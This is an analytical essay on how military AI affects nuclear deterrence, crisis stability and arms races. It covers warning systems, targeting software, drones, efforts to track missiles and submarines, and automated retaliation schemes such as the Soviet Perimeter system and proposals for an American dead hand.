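# Military AI and deterrence: avoiding overreach, accidental war and arms races

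## What deterrence, escalation and overreach mean for forces that use AI

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising a tank in a video feed, predicting where an enemy unit will move or steering a drone. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by convincing it that the attempt would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Armed forces now put AI into the warning networks, targeting software and weapons that their deterrent threats depend on. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, uses the political scientist Michael Horowitz's comparison that AI resembles electricity more than it resembles nuclear weapons, because forces build it into other things. Its effect on the chance of war therefore depends on what they build it into.

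Missile warning is one use of AI that could either reduce or increase the risk of escalation. A state that fears nuclear attack uses infrared satellites to detect the heat of a rocket launch, and checks any alert against ground radar. According to the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Department believes that China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which it would fire its own missiles before the incoming ones explode. The Department attributes the speed of detection to sensors, without mentioning AI. AI would be used to tell a launch from noise in a mass of sensor data. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes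 nuclear?* (2025), a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more of the data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate.

Leaders can use the extra minutes to wait for a second sensor or telephone the other capital. Fast warning also deters, since a rival that cannot catch missiles on the ground has less to gain from surprise. But the same speed makes it practicable to launch on warning alone, and a false alarm could then quickly lead to a real launch. Under such a policy, leaders may have only minutes to decide, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, while in other situations they may have days or weeks. The launch policy probably matters more here than the quality of the algorithm.

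### Military uses of AI in 2026

Five uses bear most directly on deterrence: decision support, early warning, uncrewed weapons, cyber agents and logistics. They are at very different stages.

A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sort such systems by function in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Descriptive systems show the current situation, predictive ones estimate what may happen next, and prescriptive ones propose a course of action. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports and maps. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported a Pentagon official's count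 of over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January. A second official said that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that took place between the two counts.

Officials cited by Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, claim more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of that campaign, or about one every three minutes. These figures do not show how many of the targets were the right ones, or how long anyone spent on each, since staffs may have prepared many of them in advance. But the pace helps explain the concern, reported by Chatham House, that people lack the time to assess what a targeting system recommends.

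Uncrewed weapons with some AI on board are in regular use in Ukraine. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone that dozens of Ukrainian units fly. A pilot steers it towards the enemy and selects a target. Once the onboard computer has locked on, the drone flies up to the last 500 metres by itself, which makes it hard to jam. Ground robots lag behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported in December that a Ukrainian brigade had tested an AI navigation system on a ground vehicle in combat, but the system is still some way from general service. On the Russian side, a Ukrainian air-defence colonel says that Geran-4 attack drones use machine vision to recognise and follow targets. He also suspects that Russia plans its raids with AI, which Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența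 artificială în războiul cu drone*, a Romanian newspaper report, presents as his own assessment.

China's use of military AI is harder to assess. In August 2026 China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) showed army troops exercising with robot dogs and drones. UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training* relays Chinese military press accounts of young pilots practising in simulators with "loyal wingmen", uncrewed aircraft that accompany a crewed fighter. Liang's *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (2026) summarises an article in which a research institute of the state electronics group CETC describes a move from small demonstrations of drone swarms to systematic deployment. CETC has an interest in saying so, and experts told Euronews' *Inside China's race to militarise artificial intelligence* (2026) that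 the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear.

Procurement records give a better view of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests cover decision support, targeting, sensing and cyber operations. Most of the requests they reviewed have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and they found none for a major weapon system. They take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting and prototyping. So the PLA trains with uncrewed equipment and is seeking proposals for nearly everything else, and outsiders do not know how much of it works in the field.

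The public evidence on early warning and cyber agents is mostly about what militaries intend to do. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into both nuclear command and control and conventional forces. A cyber agent is a program that carries out a series of steps in a computer network without a person directing each one. An attacker could use it to find a flaw, break in, avoid detection and deliver malicious code, while a defender could use it to find and close the same flaw. DefenseScoop (2025) notes that the Pentagon lists cyber operations among the purposes for which China invested in AI during 2024, but this investment does not show that China has fielded a cyber agent.

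Logistics is the oldest of the five and the least discussed. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, the United States developed the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool in the late 1980s to plan the movement of people and supplies. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Maven is now expanding into similar work on supply chains and force readiness. The expansion responds to a weakness that Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described to Harper's audience. He said the department is good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains for a war that lasts 90 or 180 days. This matters for deterrence because a rival that expects its opponent to run out of munitions in two months has reason to discount the threat.

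### The parts of deterrence

A deterrent threat needs capability, credibility and communication. The state that makes it must be able to carry it out, and the rival must believe that it would and know which act would trigger it. The threat's effect therefore depends on how the rival interprets it, and a threat that seems obvious in Washington may be understood differently in Moscow. Lonergan notes that Russian strategists tend to treat deterrence as a continuum that extends into the fighting, while Western theory treats the first use of force as a failure of deterrence.

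Lonergan concludes that AI capabilities are especially hard to reveal or display as a signal. A government can show a missile in a parade, but onlookers can't see how good its targeting software is. States also have reasons to keep such software secret, and even its engineers may be unable to explain a given output.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, for example with sea drones that could sink an invasion fleet as it crosses. Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with unacceptable damage in return, such as strikes on bases deep in its own territory. Both can fail without assurance, which is the promise that a rival who holds back will not be attacked. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose Cold War work supplied much of the theory, held that a threat has to come with this promise.

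A little arithmetic makes the reason plain. Suppose that an attack would bring the rival a gain *G*, and that punishment would cost it *C*. The rival puts the chance of punishment at *p* if it attacks and at *q* if it holds back. Attacking is then worth *G* − *pC*, and holding back is worth −*qC*. The rival does better by holding back only if

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*

Suppose the gain from attacking is 10, the punishment is 100, and *p*, the rival's chance of being hit if it attacks, is one half. The rival is deterred when (*p* − *q*) × 100 is greater than 10, where *q* is its chance of being hit if it stays quiet. If it feels safe staying quiet, *q* is zero, the left side is 50, and it does not attack. If it comes to believe it has a 45 per cent chance of being hit whatever it does, the left side falls to 5 and attacking becomes the better choice, even though the threat is as large and credible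 as before. If *q* equals *p*, no punishment is large enough to deter it. Denial changes the other side of the inequality by reducing the gain the rival can expect. The numbers are invented and real governments do not calculate like this, but the effect of punishment depends on the difference between *p* and *q* whatever numbers are used.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in intensity or extent past a point that at least one side regards as critical. SIPRI's work on escalation to nuclear use distinguishes three kinds.

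Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it. For example, a government that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to force the other side to stop.

Escalation is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect, usually because the act crosses a threshold that matters to its rival. SIPRI gives the example of a sophisticated, AI-aided cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker means to hamper only the conventional forces, but the victim sees an attempt to disable its nuclear deterrent and responds accordingly. Something similar has already happened in the war in Ukraine, where SIPRI reports that Ukrainian forces have used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft among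 the aerospace attacks that might lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine could not have been certain beforehand where Russia's threshold lay.

Accidental escalation comes from a mistaken or unauthorised action. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If his superiors had been told the alert was genuine and had fired in response, they would have started a nuclear war by accident.

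People often confuse accidental escalation with inadvertent escalation. Better testing and stricter authorisation guard against accidents, but they do little to prevent inadvertent escalation, where the equipment works, the crew follows orders and the strike hits its intended target.

### Overreach, unintended conflict and the arms-race spiral

Technological overreach means relying on a military technology beyond what testing, doctrine and operators can support. This can happen even when the technology is sound, such as when a target-recognition model performs well on the vehicles and terrain in its training data and a commander trusts it elsewhere. Unintended conflict is a war, or the widening of one, that results from inadvertent or accidental escalation. An arms-race spiral is a series of build-ups in which each side reacts to the other and neither gains security. The security dilemma,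 in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe, underlies this spiral.

Arms races, overreach and unintended clashes can each bring on the others. For example, a government that fears falling behind cuts short the trials of a new system. The half-tested system then misidentifies an aircraft during a standoff and causes a clash, which convinces both governments that they need faster systems. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis drone, told NPR that if an enemy attacks with AI that decides in microseconds and the defender refuses to use AI in its own decisions, the defender has lost. That argument is hard for a country under invasion to answer, but it applies equally to the other side. A milder version of the same logic appears in policy advice. Probasco and colleagues find many Chinese requests aimed at countering perceived American advantages, and they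 recommend, among other things, that the United States speed up its own experiments. Evidently aware of the danger, they also recommend talks with Beijing about responsible use.

### Credibility against control

Many measures that make a threat more believable also make it harder to stop. Lonergan traces this through two properties of AI, autonomy and speed. Autonomy can make a threat more credible, if the state finds a way to signal it, because a rival can no longer count on a cut radio link or a hesitant leader to prevent punishment. But if a government delegates decisions to software in ways that it cannot easily reverse, its promise to spare a well-behaved rival becomes less credible. The same is true if the rival is merely unsure whether the government could reverse them. Speed has a similar effect, because punishment that arrives too fast to block may also arrive too fast to call off.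 In the terms of the inequality above, automation raises *p* and may also raise *q*.

The Belfer Center's study group finds a similar trade-off in autonomous weapons. They let a state project power cheaply, and so make credible threats without a large mobilisation, but they also create new ways for a conflict to escalate unintentionally. Mobilisation was expensive and slow, but a rival could see it happening and a government could stop it partway.

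AI need not weaken assurance. Lonergan also expects that better information about a rival's forces and intentions would help deterrence, if the algorithms are reliable and the data sound, since deterrence tends to fail when states misread each other. The conflict between credibility and control is much sharper for some forces than for others. Adevărul reports that Ukraine has automated gun turrets that use computer vision to find and shoot down attack drones. Such a turret doesn't threaten a country that sends no drones, though it could still fire on the wrong aircraft. A missile force that retaliated automatically would threaten even a rival that had done nothing, because a software fault could cause a launch.

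## Crisis stability and the temptation to strike first

A state that wants nothing from its rival may still attack it if it believes that war is coming and that the side that strikes first will suffer less. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. The idea took shape in two 1958 papers for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on whether nuclear weapons had made war between the superpowers irrational.

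### Forces that can strike second

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on the force that would survive an attack. Most Western commentators at the time thought it was enough that both sides had hydrogen bombs. One journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving an attack at about one in a million, even if each had its own base and a very strong shelter.

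Surviving an attack is only one of six things a retaliatory force must do. It must also operate safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters. A weapon that does well at one of these often does badly at another. Wohlstetter expected Polaris missile submarines to be good at surviving, but an enemy could jam the long-distance radio they depended on or destroy the centres that sent their orders.

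He argued that Soviet leaders might face defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading through their satellite states, or an American attack that they believed was coming. If American bombers were vulnerable enough, a surprise attack could then look like the smaller risk, even to leaders who did not expect to profit from a nuclear war.

Schelling (1980), in a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, notes that 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. His reasoning has the uncomfortable implication that a weapon that can only kill people gives its owner no reason to fire first, because it cannot disarm the enemy. Counterforce weapons, which are meant to destroy the enemy's missiles and bombers, are most valuable when used before the enemy has launched them.

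Builder (1978), in *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities*, took the opposite view, arguing that counterforce weapons are not inherently destabilising and that the United States needed a credible option to strike first, given the imbalances in conventional forces and in what each side had at stake. Builder was concerned with the credibility of American promises, while Schelling was concerned with what happens once a crisis has begun, so both could be right that the same weapon makes those promises more credible and a crisis more dangerous.

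Crisis stability also differs from arms-race stability, in which neither side has much reason to enlarge its forces. A treaty that helps one can hurt the other. Suppose that each side may keep ten missiles, that each missile has an even chance of destroying one of the enemy's on the ground, and that ten surviving missiles are enough to deter. A surprise attack with all ten leaves the victim five on average, too few to deter. If the limit is 100, an attack with all 100 leaves 50. Schelling warned that considering surprise attack could in this way reverse the usual view that fewer weapons are safer. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) similarly concluded that cutting the number of superpower weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because the types of weapon and how they were based mattered more.

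A state attacks preemptively because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent, and preventively because it expects the balance of power to worsen later, even if the rival has no plans to attack. Crisis stability concerns preemption. AI could also give a state a preventive motive, for instance if it expected its submarines to become easy to track within five years, but that state would have five years to find another response and far more choices than a state that expects missiles within the hour.

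### When striking looks better than waiting

A small calculation shows what the temptation depends on. Suppose that striking first costs a state *F*, mostly through retaliation by whatever enemy forces survive. If the state waits and the enemy strikes first, it loses *S*. If both hold back, the cost is zero. Let *a* be the chance that the enemy will attack, as the state sees it. Waiting then has an expected cost of *aS*, and the state prefers to strike when

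*a* > *F* / *S*

If *F* is 40 and *S* is 100, the state prefers to strike once it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 40 per cent. Suppose it then acquires better counterforce weapons, which would destroy more of the enemy's missiles on the ground and leave fewer for retaliation. If *F* falls to 20 as a result, the threshold for striking falls to 20 per cent. If instead the enemy makes its forces so hard to destroy that *F* rises to 90, the threshold rises to 90 per cent.

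Schelling's own rule is more general and gives the same answer here. He compared the loss from attacking by mistake, *F*, with the loss from wrongly failing to attack, *S* − *F*. In the first example these losses are 40 and 60, and odds of 40 to 60 are a probability of 40 per cent.

The state's threshold therefore depends heavily on how well its *enemy's* forces are protected. Schelling concluded that a state may gain by protecting its enemy's forces. He compared rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they cannot do business.

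Missile defence can move *F* in the wrong direction. Defences that a full attack would overwhelm might still stop the few missiles an enemy has left after suffering a first strike. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide defences generally eroded first-strike stability when deployed in competition with the other side's missiles.

### How one side's fear raises the other's

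The chance *a* isn't fixed, because the enemy is making the same calculation. Schelling illustrates this with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar left. But each may shoot in self-defence because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could multiply between two rational players.

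His first answer was that they do not. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both players knew both figures. The risk of attack then either stays at its initial level or becomes a certainty. In his main example, a player attacks if the other's chance of attacking by mistake is above 50 per cent. If both figures are 20 per cent, both players still choose to wait, and knowing that the other is worried changes nothing. If one player's figure is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first player, foreseeing this, attacks too.

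Each side's fear increases the other's when fear makes people more likely to shoot without their ever deciding to. This happens with nervous people and with warning systems, which can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will demand less evidence before it responds. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to start a war over a false alarm. Its rival is then in greater danger and has reason to demand less evidence too.

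A simple version with invented numbers shows how the risk depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that each side starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, and adds half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. Both go from 5 to 7.5, then to 8.75, and settle at 10 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the risk climbs towards 50 per cent, and a government that would strike first once it saw a 40 per cent risk of attack would decide to do so before the risk levelled off. In general, the risk settles at the starting risk divided by (1 − *k*), where *k* is the number of points added for each point of danger seen. If *k* reaches 1, the risk does not settle.

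Both sides would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence before striking. Schelling saw that such a promise is hard to verify, because it concerns how a government will interpret its instruments in an emergency, and an inspector can examine only the instruments. Software makes verification harder because an operator can change the confidence level that triggers an alert without altering anything a satellite could photograph.

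### Can AI find the missiles?

The main claims about AI and first strikes can all be stated in terms of *F*, *S* and *a*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) presents both sides and says there is not enough evidence to settle the debate, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into their nuclear forces.

The claim about mobile missiles is that AI will lower *F* for the attacker. Russia, China and North Korea carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. Drones could watch for the trucks continuously, and algorithms could combine their video with satellite images and intercepted signals fast enough to track each truck almost in real time. Accurate conventional or nuclear weapons would then destroy the trucks.

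Horowitz objects that an attacker who finds a launcher must still pass its position to a weapon, launch the weapon and wait for it to arrive, and by then the launcher has moved. After 15 minutes, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 300 square kilometres on open ground. The attacker could keep tracking the truck and correct the weapon's course in flight, but Horowitz thinks this would rely heavily on unproven technology.

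A first strike also has to work against all the launchers at once. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 50 is about half of 1 per cent, and on average five survive. If the attacker's chance against each launcher improves to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 50 rises to about 60 per cent. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which real attempts would not. Still, the calculation shows why the objection is strong today and why it could weaken quickly if several technologies improved together.

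The side hiding its weapons can use AI too. Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) treats deception as central and argues that AI may make war more uncertain rather than less. A country with 50 launchers might build 200 decoys with matching heat and radar signatures. An attacker who cannot tell them apart must track and hit 250 targets. The defender can also corrupt the data used to train the attacker's models. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the journal roundtable that included Horowitz's article, notes that armed forces everywhere have an incentive to do this.

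Deception protects launchers whether or not the attacker suspects it, but it deters only an attacker that knows it might have been fooled. An attacker that trusts its software and believes it has found every launcher may strike even though it has missed some.

The defender's beliefs matter as well. Wohlstetter's warning not to confuse one's own uncertainty with the enemy's applies here. Doubt about whether the attacker's tracking works gives the attacker a reason to hold back, but it gives the defender a reason to worry, and perhaps to fire before it loses its missiles. Because states keep targeting software secret, as Lonergan points out, a tracking system that performs badly could still frighten the country it is aimed at.

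### Can AI find the submarines?

Missile submarines are the most secure part of most second-strike forces, so a way to track them would matter more than any threat to truck-mounted missiles. The proposal is to place sensors in narrow waters that submarines must pass through, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and to use AI to pick out a submarine's faint noise from the sounds of the sea. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American project that sought to build oceanographic datasets and train algorithms to track submarines better than people can.

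Physical limits remain even with better pattern recognition. Radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, and sound travels far but slowly and carries little data. An underwater drone that detects a submarine therefore has trouble reporting it. If the drone comes up to use a radio, it may lose the submarine. A drone small enough to be cheap also has little room for batteries, and it must stay quiet enough to avoid detection. Horowitz judges that finding even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that it would require progress in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

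This objection seems the best supported, because it rests on physics and not on how clever the defender is. But it doesn't rule out a gradual loss of confidence. A navy that detects a submarine leaving port would still have to find it again three weeks later, though that may not be very reassuring to a country with only one or two submarines at sea.

### Command networks and the time to decide

An attacker might not need to find the missiles if it could stop the order to fire them. Getting that order through is Wohlstetter's third hurdle, and AI could help an attacker look for flaws in the networks that carry it. The roundtable's introduction describes a cyberattack that cuts nuclear forces off from their leaders or corrupts the information that reaches them. It adds that an attacker using no nuclear weapons might expect its victim to hesitate before using them in reply. Retaliation then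 becomes less likely, so *F* falls even if every missile survives.

The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither country had nuclear weapons, so these operations are poor evidence of how well a cyberattack would work against a nuclear-armed country's command network. A country attacking such a network would be staking its survival on a single attempt that it could not fully test beforehand without revealing the flaw it meant to exploit. The defender can use the same tools to find and repair flaws.

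A frightened defender might launch on warning, give local commanders authority to fire, or automate its retaliation. Each of these makes a first strike less attractive to a calculating enemy, but also raises the chance of a launch that nobody at the top ordered, and so raises *a* for the other side.

The last claim is that if AI makes conventional war much faster, leaders may fear losing before they have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz adds, drawing on Daniel Kahneman, that people under time pressure rely more on intuition and less on deliberate thought. A leader who has five minutes rather than an hour must act on the first estimate and cannot wait to see whether *a* goes up or down.

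One reply is that faster recognition of a launch can give back some of the time, as the case of missile warning showed. Another is Horowitz's observation that nuclear war plans already assume that things have gone badly and time is short, so a rapid conventional defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He concedes that this is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. Better warning also does not always calm a crisis. Schelling thought that some improvements to a warning system could leave both sides accepting more false alarms than before, if each used the improvement to become quicker to strike.

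### Will secure states take fewer risks with AI?

AI affects how secure a state's forces are, but Horowitz mainly argues that this security affects how the state uses AI. He expects that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A secure state has little to gain from a faster or more automatic system and a good deal to lose if the system is unreliable. A state that fears losing its whole force in the first hour may accept the unreliability.

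Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, which see themselves as vulnerable, would find automation more tempting than the United States does. American behaviour is consistent with this: the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, and the general in charge of the bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted a crew on the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, however, has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait for years off an enemy coast, though how close it is to deployment is disputed.

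Russia is weaker evidence than it seems that doubts about a second strike lead states to seek uncrewed nuclear weapons. It has a very large nuclear arsenal, with submarines and mobile missiles, and few analysts doubt that it could retaliate. Horowitz explains its interest in these weapons by its conventional inferiority, which makes it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That may be right, but it is a different cause. He also argues that autocratic governments may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. Since Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, one cannot tell from their behaviour which explanation is correct.

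It would count against the argument if a state with a secure force, such as the United States, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or let an algorithm's warning trigger a launch. So would vulnerable states having the technology and not using it for a decade. The most informative test would be to follow a single country as its forces change. China is building up its nuclear forces, and if the argument is right, it should become less willing to adopt risky automation as its confidence grows. The US Department of Defense believes China is moving towards launching before incoming missiles explode, which fits poorly with this prediction, though the Department does not connect that policy with AI.

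Any such test needs a measure of a state's confidence that does not depend on its AI policy. If analysts infer that a state feels insecure because it has automated, no evidence could disprove the argument. Peacetime alert levels or the share of submarines kept at sea might serve. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, but such promises are less useful as a measure because they are easy to make and hard to verify.

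If Horowitz is right, a navy that learns to track its rival's submarines gains an advantage in war but makes that rival more dangerous in peacetime, because the rival has a new reason to hand decisions to machines it would otherwise not have trusted.

### How often do states strike out of fear?

One objection to the whole theory is that states hardly ever do what it describes. Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) found three wars since 1816 that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. Robert Powell's *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) helps explain why there are so few. A government in a crisis can usually back down, so striking first has to look better than both waiting and making concessions. The calculation with *F* and *S* leaves out the option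 of backing down, so it makes war look more likely than it is.

Suppose that backing down would mean a loss of 15, on the same scale as before, and would reliably end the crisis. A state with an *F* of 40 would then never choose to strike, however sure it was that waiting meant being attacked. It would strike only if concession looked worse than 40 or no longer seemed likely to stop the enemy. These conditions are close to the circumstances Wohlstetter himself listed, in which Soviet leaders attack because every alternative has become terrible. Something other than a first-strike advantage has to create such a situation, though the advantage makes it more dangerous.

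The objection has limits. In almost all the crises in Reiter's period, at most one side had nuclear weapons. Where both sides had them, the superpowers had spent heavily on submarines and hardened silos, partly because of arguments like Wohlstetter's, and that spending may help explain the low number of preemptive wars. Backing down also takes time. A government has to make the offer, and its rival has to receive and believe it, before either side's estimate of *a* passes the threshold.

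## Credible threats and the cost of handing them to machines

A government that promises nuclear retaliation on behalf of an ally has to convince its rival that it would keep the promise, even though its own cities might be destroyed in return. French president Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. A rival that shares this doubt may attack, however large the American arsenal is. Schelling described two ways around the problem.

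### Binding oneself and leaving something to chance

A state can make a threat credible by binding itself in advance so that it can no longer back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window, because then only the other driver can prevent the crash. This works only if the other driver sees him do it and has not already thrown out his own wheel.

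The other way to make a threat credible is to leave something to chance. A state can't plausibly threaten to start a suicidal war on purpose, but it can do things that might lead to one. Schelling imagined two climbers roped together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, until the other gives in.

Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, and a disputed island is worth 10 to the rival and 30 to the threatening state. Neither would deliberately start a war over the island. But the rival does better to give it up once the risk of war passes 1 per cent, since 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. The threatening state can tolerate a risk of up to 3 per cent, so any risk between 1 and 3 per cent works in its favour. In practice nobody can measure or set the risk so precisely, and it accumulates over repeated crises. At 2 per cent per crisis,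 the chance of at least one nuclear war in 35 crises is just over half.

The danger must also fall when the rival backs down. Otherwise *p*, the chance of punishment after an attack, is no higher than *q*, the chance without one, and the rival loses its reason to comply.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, took self-binding to its limit in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could kill everyone on earth, wired to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If the sensors registered, say, five nuclear explosions, the computer would set the device off. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. His doomsday machine could do well on everything except control, and he rejected it because nobody could step in if deterrence failed even once.

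*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that automation seems to offer this kind of commitment because a computer will carry out an irrational threat unless someone has programmed it not to. But the commitment comes from the lack of an override, so a simple mechanical trigger would bind its owner just as tightly. AI adds the ability to recognise more complicated events. A trigger that responds to a nuclear explosion can protect only against nuclear attack, whereas one that could recognise an enemy air force preparing to intervene could protect a conquest, though it could also be wrong in many more ways.

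### Perimeter, Poseidon and the call for an American dead hand

The closest known system to Kahn's machine is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built late in the Cold War. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to watch for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) likewise calls the system semiautomated.

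Other accounts leave out the official. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, cite the journalist David Hoffman's description of a system that became "ultrafast and automated" once Soviet leaders had given the order. Their follow-up in War on the Rocks five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes special missiles that launch after a loss of contact and transmit authorisation codes to the remaining nuclear forces. Horowitz notes that analysts disagree even about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it.

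The disagreement matters because an official in the bunker could refuse, as Petrov in effect did in 1983 when he judged an alert to be false. But all these accounts agree that the leaders had to activate the system first, and that it took over only when they appeared to be dead or cut off. The Soviet government never announced the system, which is odd if the purpose was to frighten Washington. Lowther and McGiffin think it was meant partly to deter attacks on the leadership and partly to let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike without losing the chance to retaliate. The second purpose doesn't require publicity, and a leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

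Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo, in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under nuclear power. Poseidon would add to Russia's means of punishment, but it would not by itself commit Russia to using them, because somebody still has to order the attack. If a Poseidon waited off an enemy coast, Russia would have trouble reaching it by radio, and would have to either accept that an order might not arrive or let the torpedo act without one.

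Poseidon has already affected the American debate. Lowther and McGiffin include it among the weapons that could disable the US nuclear command system before it can respond. During the Cold War, a president could expect about 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile and 15 minutes' warning of a submarine-launched one. Lowther and McGiffin cite an estimate of six minutes for a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more. They propose a system to detect an attack, select a response that the president has approved in advance, and order it.

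The follow-up describes how this might work. In peacetime, a new president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning of an attack and remind the president which of these choices fits it best. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the rival so. It would then match an incoming strike to the nearest scenario and authorise the response by itself. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and if they disagreed, the system would bring in a person.

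A rebuttal in War on the Rocks calls the idea "a recipe for disaster" and says it exaggerates both the threat and what future automation can do. The case for the idea depends largely on whether the president really has to decide in six minutes. If enough submarines would survive a first strike, retaliation can wait for hours. Fast missiles would still endanger the president and the communication links, but a surviving officer with authority to act would be another way to address that danger. Lowther and McGiffin themselves include forces that can absorb a first strike among the alternatives, and say their main concern is the shrinking time to decide, whichever solution Washington picks.

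### Would a leader give up the last word?

Horowitz argues that many warnings about automated launch overlook how much leaders dislike limiting their own choices. A leader who has handed the decision to a machine cannot respond to an apology, a mistake or a better offer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) goes further, arguing that no politician would give a machine the most important decision of his or her life, and that authoritarian rulers would be even less willing to. In China, the authority to order a nuclear launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the head of the Communist Party. On this view, the American and Chinese pledge to keep launch decisions under human control was easy to make because neither leader had wanted to delegate them.

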